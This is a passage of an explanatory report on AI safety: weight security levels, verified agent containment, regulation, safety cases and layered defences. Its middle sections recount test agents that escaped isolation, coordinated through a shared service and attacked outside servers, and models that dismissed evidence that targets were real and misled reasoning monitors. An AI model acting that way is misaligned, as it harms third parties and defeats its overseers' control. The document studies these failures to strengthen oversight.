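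The usual reply is that an independent checker reduces this dependence. A proof's author doesn't have to be honest, because a correct kernel rejects any false step. Programs can also come with proofs, and a gatekeeper can refuse any program that lacks one, as in the reply to Rice's theorem. But it will refuse some harmless programs too. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have failed to settle the conjecture since 1742, so nobody can yet prove the program safe.

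Pérez-Acle also recommends requirements that can be checked from a finite record. For example, a short log can confirm that a program published a signed statement before it acted. A requirement that the program never do something forbidden doesn't qualify, because no amount of observation can confirm it.

How far the reply works depends on the job.

| What an AI system produces | A check that doesn't rely on that system | What the check can miss |
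|---|---|---|
| A proof | A small kernel verifies every step | A theorem that doesn't say what people meant |
| Ordinary code | Tests and outside reviewers | Faults that only rare inputs trigger |
| A training method | A benchmark the system has never seen | Failures for which no benchmark exists |
| An audit or safety case | People who re-examine the evidence | Errors that the reviewers can't spot |

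The reply is strong for proofs but weak for audits. Developers can depend less on training by asking for a proof instead of a review, but only when they can state the theorem to be proved. When they can't, they can have a second model review the first one's work, though this helps less if both models tend to make the same mistakes.

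## Securing the computers on which AI systems run

Training, testing and reviewing a model protect people only while it runs on computers that its developer controls. Security work aims to preserve that control, and it includes three different tasks. Developers have to keep thieves from copying a model's weights, and they have to confine AI agents to the environments where they have permission to work. Everyone who runs important computers, including hospitals and power companies, has to harden them against attackers who use AI.

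Most other safety work depends on protecting the weights and containing the agents. A thief can retrain a stolen model, which undoes the developer's training and means the earlier test results no longer apply. An agent that escapes its environment keeps its training, but it is beyond the reach of the monitoring that would have detected a problem and the staff who could have stopped it. Hardening outside computers limits the damage when a thief or an agent gets through, and it also helps against models that anyone can download, but other safety work doesn't depend on it in the same way.

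### Protecting the weights

Running a stolen AI model costs far less than training a leading one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, notes that training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, whereas running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief would need to know the model's architecture as well as have its weights, but might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

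RAND defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

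These attackers differ greatly in ability. RAND (2024) estimated that an amateur attacking flaws in the software that runs a model would have less than a 20 per cent chance of success, and the most capable states more than 80 per cent. Level 5 therefore requires measures that include eight independent layers of protection, formal verification of key hardware and, except for models in commercial use, a network with no outside connection. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. Its experts mostly agreed about the lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state that made the theft a priority.

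Experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave a system that holds a model's weights. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, and the model sends customers ten million 2-kilobyte replies a day, or 20 gigabytes in total. If hardware limits outgoing traffic to that amount, a thief who took over the whole connection would need 100 days to copy the weights, and customers would notice the missing replies on the first day. Some experts thought such limits would be extremely useful and do little harm to legitimate use. Others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. For example, a company that began to sell video would have to raise the limit considerably.

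A limit on one connection doesn't protect a second copy of the weights on a researcher's laptop. RAND warned that extra defences against one kind of attack don't make up for a gap elsewhere, so additional security spending should go to the weakest point, which may be a contractor or an unlocked door.

Leading developers remain well below the top of the scale. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report from December, says that security assessments place both companies at or below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied their practices, says that neither fully meets level 3. Anthropic had already said in August that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and that no leading developer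 had reached the level required.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls and estimates that a developer could put them in place within six to 12 months. However, RAND also said in 2024 that laboratories could adopt seven urgent measures within a year, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems. Leading developers still fall short of level 3, perhaps more because they haven't prioritised it than because it is difficult. They also have more to protect every month, and Anthropic concluded in April 2026 that its exposure was growing faster than its defences.

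For Level 5, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) concentrates on work that developers must plan years ahead, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. A laboratory that waits until it has a model that a state would do its utmost to steal will have started too late. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, by which time it thought powerful AI might exist. By October it had built prototype environments to test how much such networks would reduce productivity, but had postponed the physical security that would accompany them. It aims to harden its systems more generally by July 2027.

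Even perfect protection of the weights would leave the methods behind AI progress exposed. According to a later RAND report, these methods are much harder to contain than the weights, which are one very large file, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A rival state that learned them could train its own model if it had the necessary computers.

### The agents that got out

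In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several unreleased or recent models could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to use a shared internal service to leave one another messages and reach the internet. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find help with the test. METR (2026), an institute that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the number of attackers.

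The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says the agents did not affect its customers' data.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how several protections failed when AI agents carried out an attack during tests. Training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating, and many agents continued after reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized, though others refused to take part. OpenAI had tested the agents' isolated environment, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in it. OpenAI's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running during these tests.

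Staff also missed chances to stop the agents. In late May, a team saw one agent using the message system and also saw forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff found the messages after a security alert but decided the test could continue. After an outage in early July, the security team rebuilt the service without understanding what the agents had been doing in it. The agents had internet access again by 8 July, and OpenAI didn't connect them with the attack until 20 July.

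OpenAI's disclosure the next day prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organizations. The models did not need to break out of the test environments, which an outside firm had built, because a misunderstanding had left them connected to the internet. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access. In one case Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, its malicious software ran on 15 real systems.

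The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Congressman Greg Casar complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's reply to him suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic's first search had missed a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as severe. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

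| Protection | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Many agents continued despite doubts about permission | Models took harmful actions and explained away evidence that the targets were real or off limits |
| Isolation | Agents got through by exploiting unknown flaws | Someone had left the connection open |
| Monitoring | Existing monitors of reasoning did not cover these tests | Staff generally had only a sample of test records reviewed, afterwards |
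| Response | Staff saw warnings from late May but let tests continue or resume | No alarm prompted a response until the July search |

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation, but later withdrew that reading. Researchers replayed the most worrying case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with clearer evidence that the targets were real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence became unambiguous. In a simulated version of the case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the models wrote, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

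Better training would therefore have helped, but working isolation would have prevented Anthropic's incidents whatever the models were like. OpenAI had isolation, but it failed, so OpenAI also needed monitors and a quicker response. OpenAI estimates that the monitors it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had studied the attack by then. OpenAI also found that running a model with the instructions and software used in its public products could make it over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test.

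The laboratories already had useful protections but had not applied them to their own tests, because they wanted to measure what a model can do without safeguards. That left the tests almost entirely dependent on isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. Extending existing monitors to every risky test would probably take much less work than inventing new protections, and it looks like one of the best uses of additional effort.

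But monitors that read a model's reasoning can be misled by it. When Anthropic tested new monitors on records of its incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because they, like the model, accepted the argument that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions, reliably caught such behaviour in its tests.

### A boundary that ignores intentions

An AI agent acts through ordinary software, usually called an agentic framework, which receives and carries out the actions a model chooses. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) treat this software as a boundary and prove that it enforces a policy. They verified PocketFlow, a very small framework, with four types of action. Their policy lets the agent read files only inside one folder, use only approved tools, and take no more than a fixed number of steps.

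Let s be the state of the framework, including the number of steps so far. Let a be the action the model requests, e what the framework does in response, and s′ the state afterwards. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that each step either meets or violates. The theorem states that every step meets the condition for every possible sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, ….

Suppose the folder is called "work" and the limit is 50 steps. If the model asks on step 12 for a file in "work", the framework reads the file. If it asks for a payroll file outside "work", or for anything on step 51, the framework does nothing, which never breaks the policy. Much like the proof about the valve, this proof goes through such cases to show that the first state is acceptable and that each step from an acceptable state meets the policy and leads to another acceptable state, so it covers runs of any length. To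 keep this manageable, Moon and Varshney prove it for a simplified description of the framework, then prove that every step of a more detailed description matches a step of the simplified one in a way that preserves safety.

The proof doesn't depend on the model's intentions, because it represents the model as a procedure with no contents that may return any action on the list. A deceptive model, a brilliant one and a random number generator are all limited to the same list. The guarantee should therefore still hold if a much more capable model replaces the current one.

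The guarantee holds only if every effect the agent can have passes through the boundary, and a flaw in the operating system or the processor could provide another route. Moon and Varshney mention a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. They recommend an ordinary isolated environment underneath as a second barrier, and a verified kernel such as seL4 could make that barrier stronger. The guarantee also requires the compiler and the software that translates the model's text into actions to work correctly.

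The policy itself may be wrong. Moon and Varshney had AI models write most of the specification and proof, and some of the results guaranteed nothing. When the template for the safety rules did not fit what an agent did, an AI model that could see the agent's code left the relevant entry blank. A rule about a blank entry is always true, so the proof succeeded and the specification passed all three automatic quality checks. A false statement about 3^x was provable for the same reason.

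The proof also does not prevent harm through permitted actions. An agent allowed to send email and write code can send a threat or plant a flaw. If it may use a general command line, almost everything is permitted. OpenAI's agents had permission to use the shared service that they later exploited, so a verified boundary that simply approved the service would have let their requests through as compliant with the policy. A narrower rule about what those requests could contain might have stopped the agents, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand.

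A short list gives a strong guarantee but a less useful agent. PocketFlow's four types of action are enough to show that the method works, and checking each path through the program took only a few seconds. Commercial frameworks may need dozens of types, and nobody knows yet how well the method will work with that many. The method is most promising for agents with narrow jobs, and for dangerous actions that few agents need, such as sending model weights to an outside address.

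### Firewalls and other people's computers

The same idea can protect power grids and water systems. Their control centres once communicated with distant equipment over dedicated wires, but many now use the internet. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says his leading candidate for demonstrating the agency's proof tools is a formally verified firewall for such connections. A firewall is a program or device that decides which messages may pass between networks.

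For an electricity substation, engineers might prove that no message reaches the controls unless the control centre signed it with its cryptographic key. They can state that property precisely, and the firewall that enforces it can be a small program. DARPA's helicopter project had already shown that verified software of this kind can withstand professional attackers. But the firewall would accept a destructive command from an attacker who had taken over the control centre, because the signature would be valid.

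Outside organizations have become easier targets. Erik Bernhardsson, co-founder of the computing company Modal, says in Newcomer's *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar* that someone can now exploit a vulnerable system within a few hours. Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organizations in its first disclosure, and neither had noticed the intrusion. However, the public site where Claude had published its malicious software automatically removed it after about an hour.

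Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. Another founder told Newcomer that continuous security monitoring has become cheap enough to be worthwhile. A third noticed that many of the flaws were in older systems, so the need for repairs might fall once owners clear the backlog. Proofs like those for the 123 libraries could help make such repairs last.

Repairing widely used software suits funders and governments better than protecting model weights does. They can pay for repairs without access to an AI laboratory, and many volunteer projects could not pay for the work themselves.

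### Slower research and fewer hands

Tight security slows people down. At levels 4 and 5, RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would greatly reduce productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. OpenAI says its new controls have come at significant cost and delayed its frontier research.

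Security could delay more capable models, which some people would welcome. More worryingly, it could also slow safety research, which often requires close access to a model. Anthropic, for example, examined Mythos 5's internal activity to investigate whether it matched the model's statements about being in a simulation. RAND suggests interfaces that let researchers work with the weights without being able to copy them. These should reduce the conflict between security and safety research, and Anthropic's prototypes may show by how much.

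None of this is a strong argument against level 3, which RAND designed for gradual adoption. It is a stronger argument against level 5, where the costs are large and experts disagree about the benefits. Even a laboratory aiming for level 5 can plan the buildings and hardware now and decide later how strictly to isolate its researchers.

Another objection is that security leaves powerful AI in very few hands. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, urged policymakers not to prohibit models with public weights, arguing that defenders need tools as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face had just turned to such models to investigate the OpenAI agents because the safeguards on advanced closed models mistook its work for an attack and blocked it, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

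A developer can guard a model's weights closely against theft, though, and still let hospitals or software maintainers use the model over the internet, with looser filters for those it trusts. Hugging Face's difficulty is a reason to arrange such access before an emergency, but not to let criminals copy the most capable models. The developer would still be choosing whom to trust, and it may have a commercial interest in the choice, since OpenAI and Anthropic both stand to make money from cyber-defence.

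Strong security also makes a laboratory harder to inspect. Anthropic sensibly removes some details from its public security plans so as not to help attackers, but this leaves outsiders less able to judge the plans. METR will have wide access to records for its investigation of the Claude incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. METR has this access only because Anthropic agreed to it, and the initial agreement runs for eight weeks.

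## What regulation adds and what it can check

METR can read Anthropic's records only because Anthropic agreed. A legislature could require such access even from companies that would never agree. Proofs, training and security help only where somebody decides to pay for them, and a law can change that decision. But a rule has little effect if nobody can tell whether a company has broken it, so the value of regulation depends heavily on what outsiders can check.

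### Why laboratories may want to be bound

Suppose two laboratories each have a new model ready and could delay its release by two months for more testing. The table uses invented figures to show one laboratory's gain or loss compared with what it would get if both released now. The other laboratory faces the same choice.

| | The other delays | The other releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | +$100 million | −$300 million |
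| Release now | +$250 million | 0 |

Two competing laboratories would gain if both delayed release, perhaps because an accident at either one would hurt the whole industry. But each does better by releasing now, whatever the other does, so neither delays. Better tests don't solve this problem, because a laboratory that delays release to run them still loses customers to one that doesn't.

Now suppose a law fines a laboratory $1 billion for skipping the tests, and the regulator catches one violation in five. The expected fine is $200 million. If the other laboratory obeys, releasing now brings only $50 million, so obeying pays better. If the other disobeys, releasing now costs $200 million and delaying costs $300 million, so releasing now is still cheaper. So each laboratory will obey only if it expects the other to. If the regulator catches 35 per cent of violations, the expected fine rises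 to $350 million, and obeying is the better choice whatever the other does.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that both companies and states face this collective action problem. They say competition pushes even well-meaning developers to neglect risks to other people, and they cite cases in which leading AI companies fell short of their own safety commitments. OpenAI wants international standards partly because it thinks they would help with such problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

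Rules can also force companies to disclose what went wrong. OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own test records, where it found three incidents it had missed. OpenAI published that account voluntarily, but another company might not disclose an incident unless a rule required it.

Under liability, regulators don't need to know which precautions are best. A developer that must pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to take precautions no inspector has thought of. The incentive weakens when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. A company worth $100 billion that risks causing $1 trillion of damage would bear at most a tenth of it.

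### What each instrument asks for

The European Union's AI Act carries the largest fines. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, 200 times the $3 million that New York can impose for a repeated violation. The National Law Review reported that an amendment of July 2026 postponed the separate duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

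The White House accord of September 2026 has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and six technology companies had signed it.

| Instrument | Evidence it calls for | Who examines the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Evaluations, including simulated attacks; risk assessments; incident reports; adequate cybersecurity | European Commission |
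| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, transparency reports and incident reports | The state and the public, mainly from the company's own documents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published safety framework and incident reports | The state and the public, mainly from the company's own documents |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | An annual audit of compliance | An independent auditor |
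| White House accord | Internal controls | An external auditor and a committee of the company's board |

Most of this evidence comes from the developer, and a law that lets companies write their own frameworks also lets them choose easy tests.

Audits need competent auditors with no stake in the result. Two California bills introduced in 2025 address this. AB 1405 would set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, as first introduced, would have let approved private bodies certify developers, giving them a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would give companies a strong reason to seek inspection, but if the certificate rests on tests that can't detect a certain danger, the developer gains protection from liability for that danger too.

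Developers can use much of the same evidence to comply with several laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses California's "catastrophic" risks and Europe's "systemic" risks together. On publishing it in May, OpenAI (2026) said that some of its internal practices already went beyond legal requirements. For such a company, the laws probably add little testing, but they let a state enforce what the company had only promised. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers models used internally only "in some cases". That gap matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

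### Fragile assurance

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments now ask for safety claims that the accepted evidence can't support. They call a claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence doesn't justify the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. For example, a company may be right that its model has no hidden objectives, even though its clean test results can't establish this.

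Singapore's AI Verify is their most favourable case. A company fills in a questionnaire about its governance and runs a set of standard tests for things such as demographic bias and resistance to specified disturbances in the input. Another party can repeat the tests and should get similar results, so a claim like "the error rates for men and women differ by less than 2 points" isn't fragile. The tests don't cover hidden objectives or deception, so a company that used them to deny either would be making a fragile claim.

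California's SB 53 receives one of Seth and Sankarapu's least favourable assessments. The law requires developers to describe how they have assessed catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents within 15 days. Seth and Sankarapu argue that this description means something only if developers can establish that a model won't escape control, and that neither tests nor documents can show this. They contrast SB 53 with SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. It would have required outside checks and the ability to shut a model down.

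Seth and Sankarapu read SB 53 too harshly. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, although they say the law dropped civil penalties. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It requires a developer to publish what it did to assess the risk, which an outsider can often check, but not to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. A company or a reader of its report makes a fragile claim when it concludes from the assessment that the model is safe.

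Their wider survey has a related weakness. They compared 21 laws, codes and other instruments with the access that outside evaluators normally get, and found none that matched on every claim. But they checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text, and several of the mismatches are based on what they think a law implies rather than what it requires. Their central argument about hidden objectives doesn't depend on the survey.

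Seth and Sankarapu therefore want evidence from inside the model. One tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a network's internal numbers to estimate, for example, whether the current reply is deceptive. They cite an experiment in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Even at those rates, most flags would be wrong if deception were rare. If one reply in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe that catches 97 per cent would flag 97 deceptive replies and about 10,000 honest ones out of a million. An investigator could use the probe to narrow a search from a million replies to about 10,000, but a regulator couldn't treat each flag as proof of deception.

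Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial. An evaluator would test the developer's claims inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps the weights secret. A probe would have to meet a standard that the developer didn't set. The developer would also have to show that disabling the parts of the network it says are responsible for refusals makes the model refuse less often, and that these parts took on their role during safety training. The evaluator would publish the result even if the claim failed. Seth and Sankarapu think that enclaves can now run probes on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but that the full set of checks is not yet feasible on the largest models. They also admit that developers could train a model to look good to the probe.

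Until such methods work, regulators could ask for claims about the software around the model, such as that an agent can't send files outside the company's network. Engineers can test a claim like this and sometimes prove it. A claim about the model itself, such as that the agent doesn't want to send files outside, is fragile for now.

### A safety case for a training run

A regulator can use a safety case to judge what a proof, test results, a security review and an audit establish together. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports each claim.

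Here is a small outline for a training run. The main claim is that the model will fail if it tries to reach a computer outside its training cluster. The percentages are invented and show how much a reviewer doubts each supporting claim.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The firewall blocks every message from the cluster to the internet | A machine-checked proof, and an inspection of the installed firewall | 1% |
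| There is no other way out | A month of failed attempts by engineers and by earlier versions of the model | 10% |
| The model is no better at hacking than those attackers | Weekly capability tests | 5% |
| Staff repeat the checks whenever they change the system | An audit of the change records | 4% |

The argument needs all four supporting claims. Whether or not the doubts about them are related, the chance that at least one claim is false is between 10 per cent, the largest doubt, and 20 per cent, the sum of the doubts. A perfect proof about the firewall would lower the upper limit only to 19 per cent. Halving the doubt about other ways out would lower the range to 5–15 per cent, so the laboratory should put its next effort there. The chance of actual harm is lower, because the model may never try to leave.

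Had someone written this outline before the attack on Hugging Face, they would have had to consider the shared internal service through which the agents escaped.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the guidelines. Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, use versions of the model from the current run to attack its own containment, and stop the run if the model recognizes tests more often than a set limit. They should keep tamper-proof records of what agents did, and a serious alert should pause the run automatically and call a member of staff.

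The timing is the most useful part of the proposal, because laboratories have mostly assessed models before release, while OpenAI's worst incident happened during testing. But the guidelines don't cover deployment, and OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyze than an aircraft or a reactor. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the guidelines might not be enough but would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out.

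OpenAI has carried out at least part of the plan. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that OpenAI had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI's advisory group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. No outside body has to agree to them, but a law could add that requirement.

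An outside reader would need to be wary of old evidence. Lee and colleagues explain that a traditional safety case stays valid until engineers change the design, whereas an AI system's risks can change with new prompts, further training or new tools. A hospital's supplier may also update the underlying model without notice. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context, so the hospital can't just reuse one that the supplier wrote for office software. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to the decision to develop a model as well as the decision to release it, and a regulator could ask for a new version at each.

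### Proving which model answered

An evaluator who has tested a model and found it acceptable may want to know whether the company is serving that same model to the public. Replies alone can't show this, because a different model can write equally good ones. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a solution and suggests that proofs like FlashProve's could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

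The provider publishes a commitment, a kind of mathematical fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. When the model answers a request, the provider can compute a proof that the reply came from the committed weights. If someone has substituted another model, the proof fails. The person checking the proof never sees the weights and needs only an ordinary processor.

The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights. Help Net Security reports that the commitment took about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. Producing the proof is more demanding, with an overhead of about 72 times that rose to 94 times under the heaviest load tested.

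A regulator wouldn't need a proof of every reply. If a provider secretly uses another model for a share q of its replies, and an inspector demands proofs for k replies chosen at random, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

With q at 1 per cent and k at 300, that is about 95 per cent. A provider that had to prove one reply in 10,000 would use only about 0.7 per cent more computing power than usual. For this to work, before the inspector chose which replies to have proved, the provider would have to record them all in a form it couldn't alter. Otherwise it could use the approved model only for the replies it expected to prove.

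The prototype isn't ready for this use. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that it works on a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, whereas companies normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. The researchers compared 192 replies from an ordinary version with the whole-number model's first choice for each token, and none matched completely. A provider would have to serve the whole-number version or accept a looser check that gives less assurance. The trusted base also needs work. The team proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, but the fast checking program has no such proof, and Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the code all agree.

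Enter.co's *FlashProve* suggests that a regulator could require companies to prove that they serve only approved models. The proof would apply only to the replies the company shows the regulator, so it couldn't reveal another model running in a different building.

A cheaper method is confidential computing, in which the chip reports what code is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that modern processors and some AI chips already offer it. This method requires trusting the chip's design and manufacturer, which a customer may accept but a rival state probably won't.

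### Six ways to check an international agreement

Baker and colleagues ask how states could verify compliance with rules on AI when each suspects the others of cheating. They consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which excludes universities and small companies. An inspector has to check that the projects a state declares follow the rules, and that the state has no undeclared ones. FlashProve could help check declared projects but not find hidden data centres.

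Regulators could draw on six sources of evidence. Chips could keep secure logs of their own activity. Separate devices could record the data passing between chips. Sensors could measure a data centre's power use, so inspectors could compare it with the work the operator declares. The other three sources are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services.

Suppose a data centre uses enough electricity to run 10,000 chips at full load, but its operator declares work for only 7,000. An inspector would ask about the other 3,000 without having to read any code. The operator might answer that its chips were running inefficiently, so the inspector would also need a good estimate of how much power the declared work should take.

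The methods that rely on people need little new technology and could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that punishes informers. The technical methods could be more precise, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round them until researchers make much more progress. They recommend starting pilot projects and simulated attacks now, so that the tools are ready when governments want them. Verification research is therefore a good candidate for funding before any treaty is in sight. However, verification devices could also leak secrets or give whoever runs them power over everyone's computers.

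States would also have to agree on what to verify. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives sample rules. Developers would commit cryptographically to every saved version of a model, and no system could be used, even internally, until it was on an approved list. Baker and colleagues warn that even perfectly verifying compliance with such a rule wouldn't show that the rule makes anyone safer. Formal proofs have the same weakness when the specification is wrong.

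### Requiring a number by law

Dalrymple and colleagues want laws that require a quantitative safety case. The strictest version might forbid a developer to train or release a model unless it could show that the yearly risk of a major disaster was below one in a million.

No developer could honestly do that for a general-purpose chatbot today, so the law would either act as a ban or encourage developers to invent assumptions that give the required number. Some supporters would welcome a ban, arguing that a company that can't put a limit on the danger shouldn't impose it on everyone else. That is reasonable, but legislators should then debate a ban openly and not present it as a documentation requirement.

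Aviation offers a more workable precedent. Regulators require catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be extremely improbable, which usually means less than about one in a billion flight hours. But the main standard for aircraft software requires more rigorous development and testing as the consequences of failure grow, without assigning programs a failure probability. Legislators could take a similar approach to AI by requiring proofs or numerical limits only for what engineers can specify, such as a firewall or the rate at which data can leave a server. For the model itself, they could require a safety case that states its main uncertainties.

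Any such document can become a form to fill in. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had treated it as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was safe. Requiring a number could make this worse, since people are less likely to question a precise figure. The best protection is probably to give a reviewer the time and authority to attack the argument, and to publish the findings.

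That reviewer may depend on the company. The American aviation regulator delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI regulators will be tempted to delegate too, because the companies employ most of the experts and have better computers. Large companies may also favour guarantees that smaller rivals can't afford to produce. A regulator could choose the auditors itself and pay them from a levy on developers. This would reduce the auditors' dependence on the companies but not remove it, since an auditor may still hope for a job at one.

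Laws also change slowly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. At that rate it would release about five more flagship models before Illinois's first audits. Legislators can reduce the delay by setting the duty in law and leaving the methods to a standards body that can revise them quickly. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up such a body by early 2027. It could work fast, but the companies would be writing their own standards, so a regulator should be able to reject them.

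Finally, a strict law might drive development abroad. Europe partly addresses this by applying its Act to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and few large developers would want to give up that market. This works less well against a laboratory that builds a dangerous model in another country and uses it only internally. Regulating that laboratory would take an agreement between states, and ARIA has doubted that they will reach one.

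## When layers of protection add up and when they fail together

No proof, training method, security measure or law is reliable enough for a laboratory to depend on it alone. The usual answer is defence in depth, or using several protections so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Dung and Mai note that OpenAI lists this as a core principle of its safety work. The value of defence in depth depends on how often the protections fail together, which people rarely quantify. One complaint in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

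### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a developer has four protections against a chatbot helping someone make a pathogen. The model refuses such requests, a filter checks its replies, a monitor looks for suspicious accounts, and the company verifies its customers' identities. Each one fails to stop one dangerous user in ten. If the failures are independent, so that one failure makes the others no more likely, the probability that all four fail is

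0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000. A single protection would have to fail a thousand times less often than these do to match that. Four mediocre protections are usually easier to build than one excellent one, and this is the main argument for defence in depth.

Now add a 1 per cent chance of a common cause, a single condition that defeats all four at once. For example, they might all depend on one internal service that lets everything through when it crashes. If c is the probability of the common cause, and q₁ to q₄ are the layers' failure rates when it is absent, the total risk is

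R = c + (1 − c) × q₁q₂q₃q₄.

If c is 0.01, the risk is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1.01 per cent. That is a hundred times higher than it would be without a common cause, which now accounts for nearly all of the risk. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, uses the same kind of common-cause term for two barriers and reaches the same conclusion. Risk assessments of nuclear plants have found that common causes account for most failures of redundant systems.

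The formula shows which improvements are worth making.

| Change | Risk that everything fails |
|---|---|
| None | 1.010% |
| Halve the failure rate of one layer | 1.005% |
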